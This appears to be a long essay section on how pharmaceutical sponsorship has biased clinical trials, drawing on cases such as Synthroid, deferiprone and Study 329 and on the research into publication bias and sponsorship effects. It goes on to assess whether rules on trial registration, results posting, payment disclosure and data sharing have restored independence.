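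The company's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. Rennie, an editor at *JAMA*, was hardly neutral, but he concedes that the company had something to argue about. Average levels of an important thyroid hormone were similar on all four products, but individual patients' levels differed, which could matter to someone switching brands. Scientists usually argue about such things in journals after both sides have published, but the contract allowed Boots to keep Dong's paper out of print for two years.

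The company had also given money to people who might have helped her. Rennie had trouble finding thyroid experts without financial ties to it. The American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from the company, debated whether to send a letter asking it to allow publication, and the members narrowly voted against doing so.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

In the early 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in inherited blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, wanted to test a drug called deferiprone. Her patients had thalassemia and needed regular blood transfusions, which gradually cause iron to build up in the organs. The standard drug for removing the iron was very hard to take, while deferiprone was a pill. Canada's Medical Research Council turned down her first application for a large trial, and its reviewers suggested a scheme in which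 a company would share the cost. The Canadian manufacturer Apotex agreed to sponsor two trials. One compared deferiprone with the standard drug, and the other followed patients from her earlier pilot study for longer.

*The Olivieri Report* (2001), from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), reconstructs what happened next from hundreds of documents. CAUT represents academics and might be expected to take an academic's side, but its *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* explains that the inquiry's three members were unpaid and agreed to serve only with measures to protect their independence.

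Early in 1996 Olivieri saw signs in the long-term trial that deferiprone was losing its effect, which would leave patients exposed to damage from iron. Apotex disputed this and opposed telling the patients. The chair of the hospital's ethics board sided with Olivieri and told her to revise the information given to patients. She submitted the new forms on 20 May. On 24 May Apotex ended both trials and warned her that she might face legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk. It said at the time that it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". Two years later it gave regulators a different reason, alleging that she had broken the trial's rules.

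The contract for the comparison trial had a secrecy clause that gave Apotex control over the data until a year after the trial ended, which the University of Toronto's policy allowed. But Olivieri had found the problem in the long-term trial, whose contract had no such clause. The warnings from Apotex's lawyers about those data evidently frightened people, but CAUT concluded that the warnings had no basis in the contract and that nobody seems to have appreciated this at the time.

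Olivieri told her patients anyway. She informed the Canadian regulator in August 1996 and presented her findings to other blood specialists that December, after a doctors' mutual defence organisation agreed to cover her legal costs. In early 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and received more warnings.

The university asked Apotex to stop threatening her, without success, but neither of her employers, the university and the hospital, gave her effective support until early 1999. The university had been discussing a large donation with Apotex since 1991, and in 1998 the two agreed in principle on $30 million for the university and its hospitals. The talks paused after the dispute became public. In 1999 the university's president wrote to the prime minister, at Apotex's request, to oppose new drug patent rules, and later apologised. The possible donation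 gave officials a reason to avoid a conflict with Apotex, though the timing doesn't prove that it made the university slower to defend her.

Gideon Koren, the colleague who had brought Apotex into the project, kept receiving research money from the company. He published favourable analyses of the trial data without disclosing this funding. He also sent anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters, and denied doing so until DNA evidence identified him. The hospital removed Olivieri as director of its programme for inherited blood diseases in January 1999, then restored her authority later that month after outsiders intervened. An earlier review commissioned by the hospital had found her at fault. CAUT rejected that review's findings as based on incorrect and sometimes false testimony, and cleared her. In *The deferiprone controversy: time to move on*, Naylor (2002), the university's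 dean of medicine, reported steady progress on recommended changes.

The case against Apotex's conduct does not depend on whether Olivieri was right about deferiprone, because patients could not give informed consent to stay in the trial if their doctor had reasonable evidence of a risk and was forbidden to mention it. Apotex was entitled to think she was wrong. An expert panel it convened in July 1996 preferred the company's reading of the data, although two of its four members later cast doubt on that conclusion. Regulators eventually licensed the drug for some patients, and *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2019 paper that Olivieri co-wrote, still describes a history of legal and academic conflict.

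Such disputes attract attention because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to how often companies interfere. Rennie cites a survey of about 2,100 life scientists, published in the same issue as Dong's paper, in which 410 had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of these, 28%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, said they did so partly to slow the spread of unwelcome results. Some of them may have been protecting their own theories rather than a sponsor.

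### How much better a drug looks when its maker pays

A more systematic approach is to collect many trials and check whether the company-funded ones have different results. The best-known attempt is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It included 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. It expressed the difference as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

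| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 63 or 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would be expected to. The difference between sponsored and independent studies is slightly larger for conclusions than for results, and Cochrane also found that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies. This suggests that some of the bias enters when people write the paper. The evidence on harms is too limited to support a conclusion.

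By the usual checks of quality, such as whether patients were properly randomised, sponsored trials were about as good as the rest. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias therefore did not come from obvious sloppiness, and a careful reader using a standard checklist would not have spotted it.

Companies presumably prefer to spend their money on trials of drugs that work, so their trials might succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, is therefore too quick to conclude that these figures can only mean that company funding biases trials.

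Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same two drugs that had different funders. Her data covered antidepressants and antipsychotics, which companies, governments and universities have tested against each other many times.

Her first example is Effexor, an antidepressant that the company Wyeth introduced in 1993, against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Wyeth alone funded 14 trials comparing the two, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In the three trials with other funding, Effexor did better in one. If Effexor really were the better drug, it should have won about as often whoever paid. The same applies if Prozac were a weak opponent, because it was the opponent in all 17 trials. (Three trials are very few, though. With 13 wins spread at random over the 17, those three would include no more than one win about 12%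 of the time.)

The full analysis repeats this comparison across 509 published trials. Paroxetine, another antidepressant, is one example. In trials that its maker sponsored, an average of 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, against 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of two points. Paroxetine's advantage was therefore 14 points larger in the trials its maker sponsored.

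Oostrom combined results measured on different scales by converting them into standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread. On average, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations better when its own maker or marketer sponsored the trial, which she calls the sponsorship effect. The average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest drug in its comparison was 0.35 standard deviations, so sponsorship increased it by 49%. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to perform best in their trial.

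She found that companies do test more effective drugs, but also choose weaker competitors to test them against. Both practices widen the gap in a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials, including the kind that Cochrane pooled, but neither can explain a gap between trials of the same pair of drugs.

Sponsored trials might also differ in other ways. They tend to come earlier in a drug's life, and a drug that has just had a lucky run of results will probably do worse later. Adjusting for time since approval reduced the effect to 0.14. Adjusting for dose, trial length, number of patients, and patients' age, sex and severity of illness left it at 0.16. The effect was larger, at 0.25, when the comparison included only company-funded trials, some paid for by one drug's maker and others by its rival. One would expect this if each company's trials favour its own product.

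The result may not hold for all of medicine. Psychiatrists measure depression by scoring patients' behaviour, which probably leaves more room for error than counting deaths. For antipsychotics alone, which had far fewer trials, the effect was not clearly different from zero.

### Trials that nobody published

Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to publication bias, which occurs when favourable results are more likely to be published. Suppose a company runs four honest trials comparing its drug with an equally good one. By luck, its drug comes out ahead in two. If the company publishes only those two, doctors will conclude that its drug is better, although nobody has falsified anything and each paper would pass a quality check.

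She had results from 77 unpublished trials. The better a sponsored drug had done, the more likely the trial was to be published, but this link was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. To estimate how many trials were missing, she looked for results from 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and could find them for 23%.

Adding the known unpublished trials to her sample reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. The effect fell by about 50% if each of those trials stood for four similar ones, and by about 90% if every trial in the sample, published or not, stood for four. The range is wide because nobody knows what the missing trials found, and she says the assumptions are strong. But the design differences she could measure explained only about 4% of the effect, so selective publication is the more likely explanation. It is also easier to fix, at least in principle, by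 making companies register trials before they know the results.

Erick Turner and colleagues had already shown how this works for antidepressants in a 2008 paper, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to give the FDA the results of their trials, including the disappointing ones. Turner's team took 74 such trials of 12 antidepressants and checked whether each had been published in a journal.

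- The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published.
- It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them.

A doctor who read every published paper would therefore have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA's files showed 38 out of 74, or 51%. The drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the files, but they still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all the FDA data.

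Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom found that journals usually published trials with poor results for drugs without a sponsor, which suggests that journals will accept disappointing results and that companies withheld the missing trials.

This makes the Dong case look less unusual. Boots needed a contract clause to stop her because she was determined to publish. In an ordinary company trial, the people who hold the results work for the company and can choose not to write them up.

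### Who runs the trials

Many sponsored trials look like academic work when published. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined the 200 most recent trials in leading medical journals that were funded entirely by companies and had at least one academic author. An academic was the corresponding author, whom readers contact, in 192 of them. Academics helped design 167 of the trials, and funders helped design even more. The table gives the figures for two later stages.

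| Stage | Trials involving the funder | Trials involving academics |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 146 | 79 |
| Writing the report | 173 | 197 |

Academics helped to write nearly all the papers but took no part in most of the analyses. Only eight of the 200 trials were independent, meaning that neither the funder nor a research company it had hired took part at any stage.

Rasmussen and colleagues also wrote to a leading academic author of each trial, and 80 answered. Of these, 29 said academics had the final say on the design. Ten said company employees or contractors whom the paper did not name had worked on the analysis or the writing. One last-named author did not know who had written the first draft.

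Published papers may understate the company's role. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) compared 69 sponsored trials in *The Lancet* with their protocols, the detailed plans that the journal asks authors to submit. In two of the trials, academics analysed the data on their own. In 64, the sponsor had influence over publication, mostly because its employees were co-authors and sometimes because it had a right to approve or comment on the paper. In at least 24, the sponsor could see results as they came in and stop the trial early for a broad range of reasons or none, much as Apotex did. Another 12 trials appeared independent, but eight of these showed signs of the sponsor's influence, such as secrecy clauses.

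Sismondo thinks people worry too much about whether company money sways academics. He reports that around 70% to 75% of what companies spend on trials goes to contract research firms, which they can direct, rather than to academics as grants. A company can choose a weak competing drug, a convenient dose or a short trial, then have its own statisticians analyse the data and a hired writer draft the paper. The academics whose names appear on it may be honest and still have had little opportunity to change anything.

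*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 such trials. Companies had paid for all or part of 409 of them, and the conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 364 of those (89%).

That figure is weak evidence of bias by itself. Companies usually drop drugs that fail in small early trials, so the large trials that follow should succeed fairly often. Siena and colleagues looked only at heavily cited trials, and doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug they can prescribe than one of a drug that failed. They also counted a conclusion as favourable if the drug was merely no worse than an existing one, or if it worked in only some of the patients. They had no comparison group of independent trials of the same drugs, and they accept that their results do not necessarily prove bias. The success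 rate was higher when companies were the only funders (279 of 303 trials) than when they shared the cost (85 of 106), but the two groups may well have been testing different kinds of drug.

### Industrial selection

A company can also shift a whole field without altering anyone's data, by funding only researchers whose methods already suit its interests. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner explored this with a computer model in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017).

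The scientists in their model want to know which of two treatments is better. They experiment, share their results and update their beliefs. But they use different methods, some of which tend to make the worse treatment look good. The company that sells that treatment funds the scientists who use those methods. With more money they run more experiments, so their results make up a growing share of the evidence. When scientists retire, their replacements tend to adopt the methods of the most productive laboratories. Eventually most of the field may use misleading methods and believe the worse treatment is better, even though every scientist has reported every result truthfully.

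The main historical example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1970s and 1980s, many cardiologists reasoned that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. Researchers could count heartbeats cheaply within days, whereas counting deaths required thousands of patients and several years. Companies had good reason to fund the researchers who counted heartbeats, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats very well. The FDA approved two of them, flecainide and encainide, in the mid-1980s.

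Then a large trial paid for by the US government found that these two drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

Holman and Bruner's model shows that company money could have led cardiology into this mistake, but not how much of the mistake was due to money. The theory was plausible, and cardiologists with no company funding believed it too. Still, the usual safeguards would not have helped much. Banning secrecy clauses makes no difference to a researcher who does not want to publish anything the sponsor would dislike, and readers who know about a grant still do not know which other methods went unfunded.

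Flint chose Dong because her earlier letter had favoured Synthroid, so it was trying, on a small scale, to select a researcher likely to produce favourable results. This failed because her next study was good enough to show that rival drugs were equivalent to Synthroid. A company that funds dozens of researchers can still benefit from this kind of selection even if a few of them produce unfavourable results.

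### What companies contribute

Most academics who work with drug companies do not feel mistreated by them. Of the 80 who answered a survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, 67 were still working with the funder or would do so again, and only one would not. Nine reported mostly minor disagreements, and three said the funder had delayed publication. Some academics influenced how their trials were designed. One recalled a sponsor that did not want to give any patients a placebo. The academics insisted because they needed the comparison to judge the drug's safety, and the sponsor agreed.

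These answers deserve some weight, but the survey reached only people whose trials had appeared in a leading journal, which would have excluded Dong in 1995. Most of the 200 people who received the survey also had other financial ties to the funder, and 120 did not answer.

The stronger defence is that companies pay for trials that would otherwise not happen. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial and an estimate that industry funds 70% of all trials. Siena and colleagues point out that public funding is limited, while companies have the expertise and organisation to run trials in many countries at once. A trial that makes a useful drug look somewhat better than it is often helps patients more than no trial, especially if readers know roughly how much to discount the results.

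Even Olivieri's case supports this argument up to a point. Both risks she reported came to light in the long-term trial, for which Apotex had supplied the drug free. Without a sponsor, she might not have been able to follow her patients long enough to notice them. But funding the research did not have to give Apotex the power to silence her, and the contract for the long-term trial did not give it that power.

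## Whether rules on drug trials restored independence

The disputes over Synthroid and deferiprone became public in the late 1990s. Over the next 15 years, medical journals and governments made rules to limit what a sponsor can do to a trial it pays for. Most of these rules make companies disclose things such as the existence of a trial, its results or their payments to doctors. Published results have probably become more reliable, and requiring companies to register trials in advance seems to have helped most. But companies still design most trials of their own drugs, and outsiders still rarely see the data.

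### What journals and universities forbid

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, said in a joint statement that its members would not review or publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Authors would have to describe the sponsor's role, and the editors might ask one author to sign a declaration that he or she had full access to the data. Betty Dong's contract would have broken these rules because it gave the maker of Synthroid a veto over her paper.

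Editors can refuse a paper, but they mostly have to believe what its authors declare, and they never hear about a study that the sponsor has stopped. Universities are in a better position to protect researchers because they sign the contracts. In 2005 Michelle Mello and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what research administrators at 107 American medical schools would accept. More than 85% said they would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish the results. They disagreed about less obvious forms of control:

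| Clause | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor may draft the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor may insert its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers may not share data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A sponsor with all three of these rights has little need for a veto. Most of the administrators also felt that competition for research money pushed them to compromise on the wording.

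*Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* (Rochon, Sekeres and colleagues, 2011) surveyed researchers in Canada, where Nancy Olivieri had her dispute with Apotex. The 2006 survey covered the previous five years. Of 376 researchers who had signed contracts for company-funded trials, 212 said that every contract restricted what they could disclose without the funder's permission, and only 28 said that none did. Yet 88% said their institution had reviewed all of these contracts, so universities were evidently reading the clauses and approving them.

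In the same survey, 124 of 460 researchers with experience of company-funded trials said the funder never had the final say over the content of papers. Another 170 said it did in some or all of their trials, and 157, about a third, were not sure. Some of these trials must have started before the editors' statement, so the survey is an imperfect test of the statement's effect.

The statement also assumes that an academic leads the trial and can vouch for it. Joffe, Bair and colleagues (2026), in *Stakeholder views about the responsibilities of principal investigators*, asked seven panels how important such a leader is to a trial's validity. The panels of company representatives and FDA officials considered the leader less important than the other panels did, especially in company-funded trials. The panels had at most ten members each and answered in 2012 and 2013, so the results are only a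 rough guide to opinion. FDA officials may care less about an academic guarantor because they can check the data themselves.

### Registration before the results are known

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children. That September the journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if it had appeared in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials starting on or after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

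Registration reveals that a trial exists but does not force the company to publish the results. The entry also names the trial's primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, so readers can check whether the published paper reports the same outcome.

Researchers responded quickly. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's registry, rose from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October.

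It is harder to show that this made the results more trustworthy. For psychiatric drugs, Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of about 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005, before the rule, and about 0.07 in later ones. She also found an effect of 0.19 in unregistered trials and practically none in registered ones, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (statistically significant only at the 10% level). But Congress also passed a law on trial results in 2007, companies began publishing more of their registered trials, and the sponsorship effect kept falling. Oostrom therefore says she cannot separate the effect of registration from these other changes.

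Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of manipulation in 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If researchers try several analyses until one passes this test, or leave out results that just fail it, a suspicious number of results will only just pass. Among trials registered after they had started, Decker and Ottaviani found a jump in the number of results at the 5% threshold, but only for primary outcomes, where the most is at stake. They found no jump among trials registered on time.

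This difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor, so it does not simply show that honest companies register early. But nobody assigned trials to the two groups at random, and a company might take more care over the trials it registers early. Decker and Ottaviani also cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no evidence that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias.

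In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had publicly registered their primary outcome in advance, and none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease, which researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not registered a different one.

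Cardiology had also changed, however. By 2000 many more patients were taking statins and other effective drugs, so a new treatment had less room to improve on ordinary care. Earlier researchers may also have already found the treatments with the largest benefits. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in how often trials used a placebo, but not these. Because a public body paid for the trials, they provide little evidence about company influence. They suggest that registration limits how much scientists' own hopes, as well as a sponsor's, affect reported results.

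The same difficulty arises with individual drugs. Plöderl argues in *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials* that fluoxetine (Prozac) did clearly better than a placebo in early trials on depressed children, but that its advantage later shrank to almost nothing. He discusses registration as one possible reason, along with sponsorship bias and patients who guess which treatment they are getting.

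Registration also works only if somebody compares the entry with the paper. A registry entry does not have to include a full analysis plan, and researchers can change it at any time. The registry keeps the old versions but does not display them prominently. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in late 2015 and early 2016. Only nine reported exactly the outcomes that the researchers had specified. The other 58 broke standards that all five journals had endorsed. The team wrote to the journals about these 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

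### Posting the results

The American law of 2007 went further than the editors' rule because it covers trials that never reach a journal. For most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, apart from the earliest safety tests, the sponsor or lead researcher must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must also post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The detailed rules did not come fully into force until 2017.

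The FDA can fine trial sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to post results, but by 2020 it had never done so. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, about 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. Companies were considerably more likely to comply than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they employ people to deal with regulators and have more to lose by antagonizing them. A university researcher whose trial has failed may have moved on to other work.

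Other governments have since made similar rules. Since January 2025, all ongoing drug trials in the European Union have had to be listed in a single public system, which also collects their results. In April 2026, Britain made it a legal requirement to register trials and to publish their results within a year. How much these laws achieve will depend on whether they are enforced.

When a company complies fully with disclosure requirements, researchers can analyse all its trials of a drug. GSK agreed to post its trial results online to settle the New York lawsuit, so *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could cover every paroxetine trial that GSK had sponsored, published or not.

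### Public records of payments

A 2010 US law requires drug and device companies to report nearly every payment they make to doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, consulting fees and research grants. Reporting began in 2013, and companies that fail to report can be fined. The agency that runs Medicare publishes the records in a searchable database, Open Payments. The payments total around $13 billion a year, more than half of which is for research.

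These records let outsiders check what authors declare. In September 2018 the *New York Times* and ProPublica used them to show that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had received millions of dollars from drug and device companies and had left company ties out of dozens of papers. Before the database existed, a journalist would have needed a leak or a lawsuit to discover this. Baselga resigned within days of the report.

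Disclosure tells readers to be suspicious, but it does not tell them how suspicious to be. Oostrom cites a 2012 experiment in which doctors read summaries of invented trials with different funders. They trusted the company-funded trials less, which sounds sensible, but they marked down the rigorous ones as well as the weak ones. Her own rough estimate is that if everybody discounted sponsored results by the right amount, doctors would write between 8% and 18% fewer prescriptions for the psychiatric drugs she studied. (This assumes that the results drive the prescriptions.)

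### Regulators who can check the data

The most powerful check on companies is the FDA's review of new drugs, which is older than any of these rules. A company seeking approval normally submits the records of individual patients as well as its own report, and the agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis. They also know which primary outcome the company chose before the trial, so they will notice if it has switched to one with better results. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's own analysis, but in 2022 they began a pilot project to test working with the raw data.

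The FDA also depends partly on the industry, because company fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. But a company owes the fee whatever the agency decides, and it cannot choose who reviews its drug. So an FDA statistician has much less reason to please the company than an academic who hopes for another grant from it.

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, but does not correct what journals print about it. *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (Kennedy, November 2026) describes a recent example. The *American Journal of Psychiatry* had published the trial of Auvelity, an antidepressant, as a clear success. Kennedy, a doctor, spent more than 200 hours reading FDA, trial and legal documents, and says they show that the agency had judged the trial negative. The journal has published his letter about it. This is the pattern Erick Turner found in antidepressant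 trials from the 1980s and 1990s, so registration has not ended it.

Outsiders can make such comparisons because the FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. The agency used to keep its reasons for rejecting a drug secret, so a company could describe them to investors as it liked. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 rejection letters, and it has since said it will release new ones promptly. It still does not publish the patients' records.

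### Data sharing

Since the 2010s some companies have let outside researchers analyse their data. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 with Medtronic, which makes a protein called Infuse that helps vertebrae fuse after back surgery. Critics had accused company-funded researchers of playing down its harms. Medtronic gave Yale all of its trial data, and Yale commissioned two teams to analyse them separately. In 2013 both teams reported that Infuse worked about as well as a graft of the patient's own bone, but they could not rule out a small increase in the risk of cancer.

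Johnson & Johnson joined the Yale Open Data Access Project in 2014 and gave Yale the final decision on who can use its trial data. A researcher submits a proposal, Yale checks that it has a scientific purpose, and the researcher then works with anonymised records on a secure system. The company can comment on proposals but cannot veto them. It joined voluntarily, however, and its competitors are not required to join.

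Journals have asked for less. Since 2018 the medical editors have required authors of trials to say whether they will share their data, but authors may answer no. Siena and colleagues also looked for shared material from the 600 heavily cited trials in their study:

| Already available to outsiders | Funded only by companies (303 trials) | Other or mixed funding (297 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 92% | 72% |
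| Statistical analysis plan | 86% | 62% |
| Data | 0.3% (1 trial) | 5% (15 trials) |

Companies are therefore more open than other funders about their plans but much less open about their data. They may be more open about plans because leading journals often publish a trial's protocol along with the paper. Of the 600 trials, 371 came with a promise to share data in some form, but only 16 had data available at the time of the study. For 82 trials, researchers would have to ask the company for the data, and for 45, nothing would be released until a regulator had approved the product.

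These figures probably understate how often data are shared, since a researcher who applies to Yale or to a company may well get them. Patients' privacy is also a good reason not to publish medical records online. But a company that reviews each request can see who wants to check its results, and why.

### Study 329

Study 329, a trial that finished before most of these rules existed, is the best-documented example of what access to data can reveal. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, sponsored the trial from 1994 to 1998 at 12 academic psychiatry centres in North America. Doctors gave 275 adolescents with major depression either the antidepressant paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks.

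The paper, *Efficacy of paroxetine in the treatment of adolescent major depression* (2001), concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". Its first author was Martin Keller of Brown University. In a press release, Brown University's *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), he called the study the first substantial evidence of a safe and effective antidepressant for this age group. (Paxil is paroxetine's brand name.)

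The paper's abstract alone could have made a careful reader suspicious. It lists two primary outcomes, both based on a standard scale that doctors use to score depression: the average fall in the score, and the share of patients who "responded", meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The abstract gives no result for either. It reports instead that paroxetine did better than the placebo at getting patients to 8 or below, which is only part of the second outcome, and on three other measures. If researchers compare enough measures, a useless drug will usually do well on some of them by luck.

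*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting, reports that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of a paper on a drug trial, starting from a summary of the sponsor's report. The paper thanked her for "editorial assistance". The named authors have denied that it was ghostwritten. The sponsor sent copies to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use the FDA had never approved.

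The 2004 lawsuit followed. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges involving paroxetine and other drugs. The charges included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and an allegation that the company had helped to prepare and publish a misleading article about Study 329.

In 2013 researchers asked GSK for the data. The company approved their analysis plan in just over five weeks and let them use the data through its own remote system. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reported the outcomes that the original protocol had specified. Depression scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.20), and none of the other outcomes in the protocol favoured either drug.

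They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among the patients taking paroxetine, partly because the first analysis had put some events in milder categories, such as "mood lability" instead of suicidality. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that the team learned this from the original forms, which they had for 34% of the patients.

Le Noury and colleagues were not neutral. One of them had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents for a class action over Study 329. Classifying side effects also takes judgement, and the original protocol had not said how to do this. The finding that the drug did not work is harder to dispute, because the company had chosen which outcomes to measure before the trial. The team put its detailed data tables and programming code online, where anybody can check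 them.

The 2001 paper is still in the literature. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that it has been cited 451 times, sometimes favourably. The journal did not mark the paper until 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern, a notice that somebody has questioned an article. Three weeks earlier the lawyer George Murgatroyd, who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking paroxetine, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher to force a retraction. Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, complained that the notice does not say what the concerns are.

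A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026. The judge considered only whether a journal article counts as a consumer good under the law Murgatroyd used, not whether the paper was accurate. Murgatroyd may file again, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal was still reviewing the paper then, almost 25 years after publishing it.

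Registration would have made the missing outcomes easy to notice in 2001 for anyone who checked. But it could not have revealed the mislabelled side effects, which were discovered only because outsiders saw patients' records. None of the rules requires a journal to correct a paper after evidence contradicts it.

### Trials that companies do not control

All these rules leave the company in charge of the trial, but some governments have also paid for their own trials. In 2005 Italy's medicines agency started a programme of independent research, funded by a 5% levy on what companies spend each year promoting drugs to doctors. The companies have no say in which studies the agency chooses. In the first three rounds, the agency gave nearly 80 million euros to about 150 studies. They covered rare diseases, comparisons between existing drugs and other subjects that companies tend to neglect.

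One of the trials it supported tested whether nine weeks of trastuzumab (Herceptin) worked as well as a year for women with a certain kind of breast cancer. The drug's maker had no reason to run such a trial, since a positive result would have cut its sales. The shorter treatment caused less damage to the heart, but the trial could not show that it was as good, so a year remained the standard. The same result would have been much harder to trust if the company had funded the trial.

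Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how much a public trial can do when the health service takes part. Researchers at Oxford started it in March 2020, with an initial public grant of about £2.1 million, to test treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Ordinary hospital staff enrolled patients with a short online form, and the researchers followed them mainly through records that the health service already kept. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%, and that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not help.

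No company had much reason to pay for a trial of dexamethasone, because its patent had long expired. Some companies supplied their own newer drugs for RECOVERY to test, but the University of Oxford was the legal sponsor, and its researchers controlled the data. The trial was unusually cheap because the health service paid most of the costs and because the main outcome, whether patients were alive after 28 days, was easy to record. By contrast, a trial of an antidepressant needs repeated interviews with each patient. A public trial of a new drug also needs the company's cooperation, since nobody else can make the drug.

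### Why some rules worked better than others

Rochon and colleagues noticed that Canadian researchers followed good practice most often where somebody outside the trial required it and checked. The other evidence fits this fairly well. Drug companies give the FDA their patients' records because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. The FDA is also responsible for enforcing the law on posting trial results, but it issued no fines for years, and more than a third of trials did not comply.

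Approval gives the regulator strong leverage because companies must apply for it, and the regulator can withhold it until it has seen the evidence. Most proposals to copy these rules for technology companies would lack this leverage. It also weakens once a drug is on the market, because withdrawing a drug that many patients take would be a drastic step for the FDA. Companies continue to run trials after approval, partly to produce material for their sales staff. Oostrom quotes Merck's chief scientist describing one of these trials as among the company's "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

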